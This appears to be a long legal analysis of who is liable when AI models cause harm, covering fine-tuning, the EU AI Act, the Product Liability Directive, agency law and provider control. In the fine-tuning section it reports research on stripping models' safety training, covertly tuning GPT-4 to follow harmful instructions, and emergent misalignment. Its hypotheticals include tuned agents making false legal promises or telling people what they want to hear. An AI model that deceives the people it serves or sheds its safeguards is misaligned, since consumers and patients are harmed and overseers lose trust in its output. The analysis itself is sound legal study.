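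The first limb concerns the model alone, so it matters mainly for the false promises. A model that invents legal assurances even when its instructions are clear and accurate is failing at the job the provider sold it for, which makes it more like a cracked brake than the pulley in Rhode Island. The provider might argue that a false sentence on a test computer hurts nobody, just as the pulley was harmless until somebody attached a belt, but the pulley did its own job properly. The consumers' case would be stronger if a rival model, or a later version of the same one, rarely made the mistake.

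The second limb covers both harms. The missing check is a fault in the calling system and not in the model, and the engineer designed that part of the system. The sign-up process may be defective as well, even if the model makes no more mistakes than its competitors. Suppose the agent signs up 20,000 people and makes a false promise to 1% of them:

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 people misled

If a salesperson's follow-up call would have corrected 90% of these mistakes, only 20 people would have remained misled. A designer who knew that the model sometimes invents things would struggle to defend leaving out such a cheap precaution.

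The company's conduct could change this. If its managers assured the engineer that a contractor had already removed the registered numbers, the engineer had some reason to leave out the check. If the engineer proposed follow-up calls and the managers refused to pay for them, the company would bear much more of the blame. The provider would then want a written record of the proposal.

The consumers would probably recover nothing under section 5, even if they proved everything it requires, because it covers harm to people and property, and they received unwanted calls and lost money. Their better claim would be negligence, based on the reasoning in the Accenture case. The people in the company's database are a definite group, and the engineer knew that the agent would call them. However, the provider may not have promised to protect them. If its contract commits it to building a system that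 treats consumers lawfully and accurately, the contract closely resembles Accenture's. A provider could omit that promise, but a court that followed the *Accellion* decision might still find a duty, because the consumers had no way to protect themselves from a system that the engineer controlled.

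## Fine-tuning the model and who counts as its maker

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the version that harms someone may not be the version the provider sold. If a customer fits a larger engine to a car, the carmaker can argue that it did not make the car that crashed. A model provider can make a similar argument if the customer retrained the model, but can hardly do so if its own staff retrained it for the customer.

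EU law has fairly detailed tests for when a company that modifies a product becomes its maker. Their drafters mostly had in mind customers who modify a provider's model, and the tests are harder to apply when the provider modifies it for the customer.

### Three ways to tune a model

**The customer tunes a published model.** Some providers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A customer can download them and fine-tune the model on its own machines, using examples it chooses. The provider doesn't see the examples or the result, and it can't recall the copy.

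**The customer tunes through the provider's service.** The tuned model normally stays on the provider's machines, so the customer can test it only by sending it questions. The provider can also test it and switch it off.

**The provider's staff tune the model for the customer.** They choose the examples and decide when the result is good enough to release.

| Arrangement | Who sees the examples | Who can test the result | Who can withdraw it |
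|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tunes a published model | The customer | The customer, with full access to the weights | The customer |
| Customer tunes through the provider's service | The customer, and the provider if the contract lets it look | Both, but the customer sees only the replies | Both |
| Provider's staff tune for the customer | Both | Both | Both |

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls a company that modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer". It suggests that a downstream developer with the weights may be better able to find and fix risks than one that tuned the model through an interface. Either may know little about how the provider trained the original, and the provider cannot predict every modification. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models,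 grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. A provider can be expected to study the training data its own staff selected, but not the data of 18,000 customers.

The tuning method also affects what an investigator could find afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, such as those in the debt-relief company's old sales calls. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the company's sales managers gave the highest rank to answers that led to a sign-up, the model might learn to give false reassurance without ever being shown a false promise, and an investigator would find no bad example in the data.

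### How tuning can weaken safeguards

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo this. Williams and colleagues review research in which experimenters removed a model's safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities. Gade and colleagues, for example, did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2.

A customer that removes safeguards on purpose is misusing the model. For ordinary customers, the more relevant risk is weakening them by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, both in published models and in models that customers could reach only through an interface. The experiment documented the risk, but it is a poor guide to how a current model would react, because the models tested are now several generations old and providers have been working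 on sturdier safeguards.

Checking the fine-tuning examples is only partly effective. Williams and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface so that it would act on harmful instructions.

Tuning a model on narrow data can also make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite this effect as a reason not to assume that a small dataset makes only a small change. A model tuned on pushy sales calls might conceivably become less honest about subjects unrelated to sales, although nobody appears to have shown this for sales calls.

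Most of this evidence comes from experiments. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of real harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is difficult to prove that the modification caused the harm.

Still, these findings make it harder for a provider to claim that some harms were unforeseeable. Negligence law generally requires a company to anticipate the kind of harm that occurred, but not its exact details. A provider that sells fine-tuning today could have predicted that tuning might make a model less careful, because researchers have been publishing that result since 2023, even if it could not have predicted the sentence "no creditor can sue you".

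A debt-relief company with no AI staff might reasonably know nothing about this research, so the provider's warnings are important. Hacker and Holweg think the original provider generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's use of the model. They make few exceptions, but one is for a provider that failed to warn about limitations it knew of. If the provider's own staff tune the model, though, a warning is a weak defence, because those staff are the people who needed to act on it.

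### Article 25 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a system or model and far fewer on the "deployer", roughly the customer. Its strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk ones, including those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure.

Article 25 sets out when another company takes over as the provider of a high-risk system. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. A customer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

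- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A company that presents a system as its own takes on the duties that go with it, even if it built no part of the system. Hacker and Holweg would extend this rule to general-purpose models by analogy. In their example, a business called Prompt Company would become the model's provider if it offered its employees a "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it called the model "UnicornGPT". Branding may be a fair reason to impose duties on a company, but it is weak evidence of who shaped the model's behaviour.

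A **substantial modification** is a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool for analysing candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification.

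Much depends on how broad the seller's original assessment was. If the retailer only retrains the system each year on new applications, that may count as routine maintenance, even if it slightly changes the results for some groups of applicants. If the seller described such retraining in the assessment, customers could more easily tune the system without becoming its provider.

**Changed purpose.** A company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. Experts disagree about more casual use. Hacker and Holweg say that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if someone checks the result by hand. Schnurr is less sure about staff who use an assistant to summarise or compare CVs, and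 warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would probably welcome a high threshold. The warning is still reasonable, because it would be odd to require a conformity assessment for summarising a CV.

When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the customer technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. The original provider may therefore owe help to a new provider it doesn't know about.

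### One third of the original computing power

Article 25 covers high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act says that someone who modifies a model should have duties only for the modification, but it doesn't specify how large a modification has to be to trigger them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a numerical threshold.

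A customer becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk to society). The European Commission's (2025) rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a provider trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, using 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The debt-relief company tunes it on 5,000 sales calls of about 2,000 tokens each, and the training goes through them four times:

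5,000 × 2,000 × 4 = 40 million tokens

Computing power is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. The size hasn't changed, so the amounts of text give the ratio:

40 million ÷ 10 trillion = 0.000004

0.000004 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The threshold is a third of the original figure:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

The company would need more than 80,000 times as much computing to reach it.

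If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed one instead. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The company's run is nearly 300 times smaller than the lower threshold.

The European Commission intended few customers to become providers. Its *General FAQ* states that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold. A customer whose modification does reach it must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but only for the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the customer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

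The threshold is easy to apply, and a business can work out its position before it starts, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that tunes a powerful model on hate speech from the message board 4chan. If computing power were the only test, the organisation would probably not be a provider, so it would have no duty under the Act to evaluate the result. Neither would the original provider, because it did not do the tuning.

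### The delays of 2026

Article 25 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains it, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

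A system already on the market before the date the new requirements apply to it gets a grace period, and the seller can keep supplying units of the same type without meeting those requirements. A significant change to the design after that date ends the grace period. This gives the provider of an old recruitment tool a reason not to retune it substantially, even if retuning would make it fairer.

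The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates companies but contains little about compensating the people they harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation and applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, including AI. An injured person must generally prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to Hacker and Holweg, a court may presume the defect or its causal role in some cases involving machine learning.

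The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of consumers' data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who had a heart attack after a clinic's fine-tuned agent told them to ignore chest pain could claim under it.

A company that modifies a product becomes its manufacturer under Article 8(2) if the modification is substantial, takes place outside the original manufacturer's control, and the company then makes the product available on the market. The new manufacturer is not liable for defects in parts it left alone. The modification also restarts the period after which claims expire.

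The original manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, even one made long after the sale. Such modifications could include later software updates and fine-tuning by the provider's own staff.

The Directive takes its definition of "substantial modification" from product-safety law where such law exists. Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI this means the AI Act's definition, so that anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model also becomes its manufacturer. A single definition would be simpler, but the AI Act's definition compares a change with an initial conformity assessment, which, as Schnurr points out, general-purpose systems have never had.

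Using the Commission's computing threshold would be worse, because a clinic that tuned a model until it gave dangerous advice would almost never count as the manufacturer of the tuned version. Hacker and Holweg would avoid this by adding a check on risk. They also accept that a company might be a manufacturer under the Directive without being a provider under the AI Act. This exception is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with their claim that the two roles should match one to one.

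Other harms, such as defamation and discrimination, fall under each member state's own law. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions its search engine automatically added to people's names. Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew of a harmful suggestion. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to both the companies that develop language models and those that tune them.

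The United States has no comparable federal statute for companies that modify AI models. The AI LEAD Act is still a bill, so American courts have to apply ordinary product liability and negligence law. Under the component supplier rule, fine-tuning a model specifically for one customer's product could count as substantial participation in that product's design.

### When the provider tunes on the customer's behalf

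Suppose the provider's staff choose examples from the clinic's records, tune the model and deliver it, while the clinic does none of the tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, anything the original provider does to its own model after the main training run, or has someone else do for it, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The one-third threshold therefore applies only to outsiders, as the law firm Orrick confirms in its summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

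The difference can be large. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that later training may have taken 40% of all the computing used for OpenAI's o1 model. That would be about two thirds of what the initial training took:

40 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.67

A customer that did this much to someone else's model would become its provider. When OpenAI does it, there is legally no new model.

This leaves the original provider responsible, which is reasonable. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, keep assessing systemic risks. But nothing requires a separate check of the clinic's version. The duties concern documentation, copyright and dangers to society at large, so a provider could meet all of them and still deliver a model that gives one clinic's patients bad advice.

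Another passage in the guidelines, however, treats a company as a model's provider if it has someone else develop the model for it and then markets it. If the clinic offered its tuned model to other clinics under its own name, it could fit that description even though the original provider's staff had done all the work. The two passages are compatible if the second covers only models built from scratch, but the guidelines do not say so.

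When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, who counts as its maker is uncertain for a different reason. The European Commission says that authorities must decide case by case whether the customer or the original provider modified the model, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. Most such services keep the weights on the provider's machines. On that factor alone, a customer that chose every training example might still not count as the one that modified the model.

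The guidelines give duties to customers who make very large changes to a model, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes will affect systemic risk. That reasoning holds when a stranger retrains a published model, but not when the provider's own employees selected the data. It would be strange to let the provider pass on responsibility for work it planned itself.

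Article 25 is similarly unclear about who has modified a high-risk system. If a model provider's staff retune a recruitment tool that the retailer bought from another company, the model provider might be the "other third-party" that made the modification, or the retailer might have made it by ordering the work. The article doesn't distinguish between the company that orders a change and the company that carries it out.

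The Product Liability Directive deals with this situation much better because its test is control. If the provider's staff tuned the clinic's model, the change was within the provider's control, so the provider remains the manufacturer and cannot blame the clinic for a defect the provider's own staff introduced. The gap is therefore mostly in the AI Act and in claims for harm that the Directive does not cover.

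Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or two companies belonging to the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. OpenAI controls its Deployment Company and owns a majority of it, so the AI Office would probably supervise the systems that company provides in Europe, with some exceptions for specially regulated sectors. It is less clear whether the rule would cover Ode, which describes itself as standalone. The rule only determines who supervises a system, and doesn't make either company liable to the people the system harms.

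### Proposals for modified models

Hacker and Holweg would keep the computing threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of who a modification could harm and how badly. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. Changing a system prompt would usually not make it a provider, unless the company used the prompt to ask for something like hate speech or deception. Tuning on biased data would, even with very little computing, and so would most reinforcement learning from human feedback.

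This test is closer to what matters than a count of arithmetic operations, but it is less predictable because competent reviewers may disagree about what counts as a major risk. A review of the examples before training may also miss emergent misalignment, which is unexpected almost by definition. The company would therefore have to test the tuned model as well. Hacker and Holweg recommend this, but a small clinic could hardly do it without help.

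One proposal is to assign liability after harm has occurred by comparing the original model with the tuned one. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the company that tuned it would be liable. If the original does produce it, the original provider would be liable, and if both contributed, an injured person could recover the whole loss from either. The proposal includes a voluntary archive of original models to make the comparison possible. Legislators could then create a presumption that a provider that had not deposited its model was at fault, unless the provider produced other evidence.

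The comparison is a good way to find out what changed, but it would be too lenient on some providers. Suppose two models behave perfectly when sold. One keeps its safeguards after ordinary tuning, while the other loses them whenever a customer trains it on a few hundred harmless documents. Both would pass, although the second is plainly the worse product to sell with a tuning service.

When Hacker and Holweg clear the original provider in their examples, they also assume that it no longer controls the modified model and has instructed its users properly. Neither assumption helps a provider whose own staff do the tuning. The comparison would still show that tuning caused the harm, but the provider would be the company that did the tuning.

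Williams and colleagues place more responsibility on the original provider. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, along with binding rules that make providers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by limiting what customers can change. Customers would have duties of their own only if they could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This approach would address models that lose their safeguards too easily. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that providers might restrict useful modifications to protect themselves.

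They define a downstream developer as one that modifies a model someone else developed, so a provider that fine-tunes its own model for a customer is not a downstream developer. Their reasons for regulating providers apply at least as strongly to this provider, because it has the resources, knows the model and sees the data.

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that fine-tuning should not be treated as ordinary use, because it changes what a model can do, and that liability should follow the ability to control that change. Zhang also proposes a duty of care throughout the tuning process, separate liability for the data, an objective test of whether the new capabilities were foreseeable, and duties to disclose risks and keep records.

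Zhang also writes about third parties, but this framework is the easiest of the three to extend to a provider's own staff. If control is the basis of liability, it shouldn't matter whose model it was originally. Separate liability for data would also help to divide responsibility when the customer supplies the examples and the provider does the training. The main difficulty is proving who controlled what, since a customer, a provider and an embedded engineer may each have controlled part of the process. The duty to keep records would be particularly useful here, because nobody can reconstruct a training run once the examples and earlier versions are gone.

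### The debt-relief company's tuned model

Suppose that in 400 of the debt-relief company's 5,000 sales calls, the salesperson said that no creditor could sue. After tuning, the agent says it too. Tuning doesn't affect whom the agent calls, so only the false promise matters here.

An expert could run 1,000 simulated calls with each of three models:

| Model | Calls with the false promise |
|---|---|
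| Original model | 3 |
| Tuned on all 5,000 calls | 70 |
| Tuned on the 4,600 calls without the promise | 5 |

These results would show that the model had learned the promise from the 400 bad calls, so whoever chose the examples and failed to remove those calls would bear most of the blame. If the third figure were 60, the cause would be harder to identify. The model would have learned a general tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and removing every false promise from the data would not have prevented it. A provider that knew tuning could have such effects would then bear more of the blame than a customer that did not know.

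If the company tuned a published model on its own machines, the provider never saw the calls and could not have tested the result. The provider is in about as good a position as one that sells only access, and perhaps a better one, because it doesn't run the model that produces the promises.

If the company used the provider's tuning service, the company still chose the training examples, but the provider's machines stored them and now produce every reply. Whether the provider should have inspected the examples depends on its contract, its privacy promises and how many customers it has. The provider would be in a weak position if it advertised the service for sales calls, knew that tuning could make a model less truthful and offered no warning or test.

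If the provider's staff tuned the model, they read at least some of the calls to clean them. The promise appeared in 8% of the calls, so anyone who read 100 at random would almost certainly have seen it.

The staff might not have known that the promise was false. But a careful team teaching a model to sell debt relief would surely have asked the company which claims were lawful and tested the model before releasing it. In an American negligence case, failing to take these steps would be the strongest evidence against the provider, if the court found that the provider owed the consumers a duty of care.

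If this case arose in Europe, the new rules would give these consumers little help. Selling debt relief does not appear to be a high-risk use, although deciding who is creditworthy would be. The tuning falls far below the Commission's threshold, so the company is not the model's provider. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the consumers' financial losses, even if the provider's staff controlled every step. They would have to rely on national law and usually prove fault.

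## Control over the deployment and the law of agency

After the sale, a provider can still change its model, filter the replies or cut the customer off, even if it never wrote a prompt or saw the customer's data. Someone harmed by the deployment may argue that this power should make the provider responsible for the harm. Agency law is the natural place to test that argument, because it makes some parties responsible for what others do under their control.

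### The right to control and control in fact

In an agency relationship, one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both have to agree to the relationship, but they don't have to call it agency. Chang explains in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), an essay on hiring software, that a contract labeling one party an independent contractor doesn't settle whether the relationship is agency.

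American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. A court therefore has to ask which company acted for the other.

Agency law requires the principal to have a right to control the agent, but not to use it. A restaurant owner who hasn't given the chef an instruction for a year still has the right to give one. Someone can also have control in practice without a right to it. If a small clinic accepts everything its consultant suggests, the consultant is running part of the clinic, even if the contract gives the consultant no authority.

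Liability also depends on how far the right of control extends. A homeowner can tell an estate agent what price to accept, which is enough control for agency, but not how to drive to a viewing. If the estate agent hits a pedestrian on the way, the homeowner is ordinarily not liable. The estate agent's employer probably would be, because employers have the right to direct how their staff do the work, and vicarious liability usually depends on that stronger right. The estate agent is liable for her own driving in either case.

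### Franchisors and hirers

A franchisor lets independent businesses trade under its name and makes them follow its standards. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), an employee of a Domino's franchise in California said an assistant manager had sexually harassed her. Domino's had detailed rules on making and delivering pizza, but the franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined the staff. The California Supreme Court held, four to three, that Domino's was not liable. A Domino's representative had allegedly told the franchisee to get rid of the assistant manager, and the dissenters thought a jury should decide what that showed about who was in charge.

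Under this approach, a franchisor answers mainly for the part of the business it controls. If Domino's had set a delivery deadline that drivers could meet only by speeding, a pedestrian hit by one of them would have a much better case than the employee did. Like a franchisor, a model provider sets standards for businesses it doesn't run. The comparison suggests asking who controlled the part of the deployment that went wrong, since a provider may have much control over what an agent says and none over whom it calls.

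Under a second rule, a company that hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness, but if it keeps control over part of the work, it must use that control with reasonable care. If it fails to, it is liable for its own carelessness, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the contractor was its agent.

The California Supreme Court decided two such cases in 2002. In *Hooker*, the state transport department had hired a contractor to build an overpass. A crane operator pulled in the crane's stabilising legs to let vehicles pass, then swung the boom without extending the legs again, and the crane tipped over and killed him. The department had the power to stop unsafe practices, but the court held that merely allowing this one did not make it liable. In *McKown*, Walmart had asked a contractor to use Walmart's forklifts and supplied one without a proper safety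 chain. A worker fell, and the court held Walmart liable because supplying the unsafe forklift had contributed to the accident.

Both men worked for the contractors and could claim workers' compensation, so a court might be less lenient towards a hirer when an outsider is hurt. The rule also fits model providers imperfectly. It applies to hirers, but the customer hires the provider, so a court would have to extend it to a supplier that keeps control over its buyer's operations. If it did, the difference between the crane and the forklift would matter a great deal to a provider that could have intervened and didn't.

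### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known AI case on agency treats the supplier as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

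Federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Mobley's main claims against Workday. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

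The judge found it irrelevant that software did the screening. She pointed to an earlier case in which a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that led to higher pensions for men. If Workday were right, she reasoned, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

She also explained why most software companies are not agents. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth, discarded everyone over forty, and emailed the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider would have taken part in choosing whom to hire.

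The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. She also dismissed the claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination, because Mobley had not said what any employer did wrong or how Workday knew about it, but she allowed him to amend that claim. The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intends it to. Mobley could therefore pursue Workday as its customers' agent, even though his claim under the ordinary rules on helping a wrongdoer had failed.

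The ruling is in tension with the usual definition of agency, under which a principal is supposed to control its agent. The judge observed that Workday's tools were not alleged to be under its customers' tight control, and treated this as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can reconfigure or disable the software, audit its results, override a rejection or end the contract, even if they rarely do.

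That answer preserves the definition but makes control nearly meaningless, because customers can also end their contract with an email service. Workday differs from the email service in that employers allegedly let it make part of a decision. This distinction is sensible, but it depends far more on delegation than on control, and a court applying a statute without the words "any agent" might not adopt it.

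### The Workday case since 2024

In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which people affected by the same policy can join one suit. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Chang. Workday argued that its software did not recommend anyone and that employers could switch off or ignore the AI features. But one feature graded how well an applicant's skills matched the job, from "strong" to "low". In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge held that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, and the order's only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants.

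Workday lost two more rulings in the summer of 2026. In June, the judge allowed claims under California's employment law and rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under California law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that the federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

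On November 10 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. A hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

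The first argument is serious, because an employer that never turned a feature on delegated nothing to it. The second is weaker. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so similar stories from both groups of employers are weak evidence of whether the software treated older people worse where it was used.

An earlier housing case shows that the result can change once a court has heard the evidence. CoreLogic sold landlords tenant-screening software and argued that it could not be liable for discrimination because landlords chose the criteria. A court rejected this argument in 2019, according to the privacy association IAPP. But after a trial in 2023, the same court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims.

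Workday sells hiring software, whereas a model provider may sell only the model on which such software runs. An employer does not delegate hiring to a provider merely because an integrator has built a screening tool on the provider's model. Chang would also not treat a company as an agent for publishing its model's weights for employers to run themselves, because nobody has asked the company to act for them. Chang would treat a provider as an agent, however, if its engineers built a retailer's screening tool and the provider ran it. This would hold even if recruiters made the final decision, as long as they almost never overrode the tool's score.

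### The customer as the provider's agent

The customer could also be the provider's agent. The provider would then be liable for the customer's wrongs, much as DISH could be for calls by the retailers that sold its television service.

A customer is rarely the provider's agent, because customers normally act for themselves. A debt-relief company, for example, sells its own programme, keeps the fees and decides how to run its business, and the provider benefits only as any supplier benefits from a busy customer. Agency also requires a right to give the agent instructions as the work goes on. A ban on fraud in a provider's terms limits what the customer may do, but it doesn't let the provider tell the customer which market to enter or whom to call.

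Even an apparently close connection may not be enough to establish agency. In *Ortega v. Powur*, a man received repeated sales calls about solar products, although his number was on the do-not-call list. He pretended to be interested to find out who was calling. The next day a man who said he was from Powur phoned and attributed the earlier calls to its "marketing team". Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026) reports that a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in March because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the callers were Powur's agents. The ruling seems harsh on someone with no access to Powur's contracts. A consumer would face the same problem in trying to prove what a model provider could order its customer to do.

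A customer might still become the provider's agent if it sold the provider's product. Suppose a clinic earns a commission for signing patients up to a health assistant that the provider sells under its own name, and the clinic follows the provider's script and instructions. If the clinic's staff misdescribe the assistant, they do so while selling it on the provider's behalf.

### Powers the provider keeps

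Providers usually keep four powers after a sale. They can use each of them over every customer at once or over a single deployment.

| Power | Used over all customers | Used over one deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Banning fraud in the standard terms | Reviewing and approving one customer's sales scripts |
| Model updates | Replacing an old version of the model | Changing one customer's version in the middle of a campaign |
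| Safety filters | Blocking the same requests for everyone | Loosening a filter because it interrupts one customer's calls |
| Suspension | Closing accounts that break the terms | Threatening to cut off a customer unless it changes whom it contacts |

Holding these powers is arguably enough to make the provider a participant, since a principal doesn't lose its right of control by leaving it unused. A provider can stop a harmful agent within minutes, far faster than a regulator could, and it may be able to change the agent's behaviour without the customer's consent. The landlord of a call centre has no comparable power over what the callers say.

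But a right to forbid conduct is different from a right to direct it. Almost every online service can change its software and close accounts, so this argument would make nearly all of them participants in their customers' businesses. The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Taamneh*, in which the plaintiffs could identify no duty to cut off users who broke the law, and with *Patterson*, in which detailed standards for one part of a business did not create liability for another. The better view is that general powers alone do not make a provider its customer's principal, and that a court should look for powers the provider used, or had agreed to use, over the deployment that caused the harm.

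A provider can still cause harm by using a general power badly. Suppose it replaces a model for all customers, and the new version stops passing calls about chest pain to the clinic's nurses. The provider did not single out the clinic, but it made the change, and the claim against it is that its own product became defective. EU law reaches a similar result through its test of whether the change was within the manufacturer's control.

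Using a power over a particular customer also shouldn't count against a provider if it made the deployment safer. Suspending a fraudulent seller is a very direct use of control, but it would be perverse to treat it as joining the fraud. A use of control should count against the provider only if it shaped the part of the deployment that caused the harm.

### The defence contracts of 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense tested how much control a provider can keep over a powerful customer. Anthropic had supplied models for classified government networks since June 2024. Its contract prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. Anthropic refused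 on February 26, and the Department then declared the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". This is close to a franchisor's defence, because Anthropic was setting outer limits on the use of its product and leaving officers free to decide everything within them.

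The government worried about a different power, Anthropic's control over the model's design. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Anthropic's models. The majority held that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). A California judge had found a parallel designation unlawful in the summer.

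The appeals court applied a procurement law and did not consider who would be liable for a wrongful death. Its reasoning could still help a plaintiff who claims that a provider's power over its model is real control. The provider could answer that the court found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might use such a power, which is weaker than proof that a provider used it in a particular operation.

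OpenAI announced its own agreement on February 28. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that largely refer to existing law and policy. Wording added on March 2 expressly bars intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI relies heavily on technical control to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and can update. Engineers with security clearance will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits, and that it could end the contract after a breach. It also called the safeguards stronger than Anthropic's, but it had an interest in saying so because it was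 defending a new and controversial contract.

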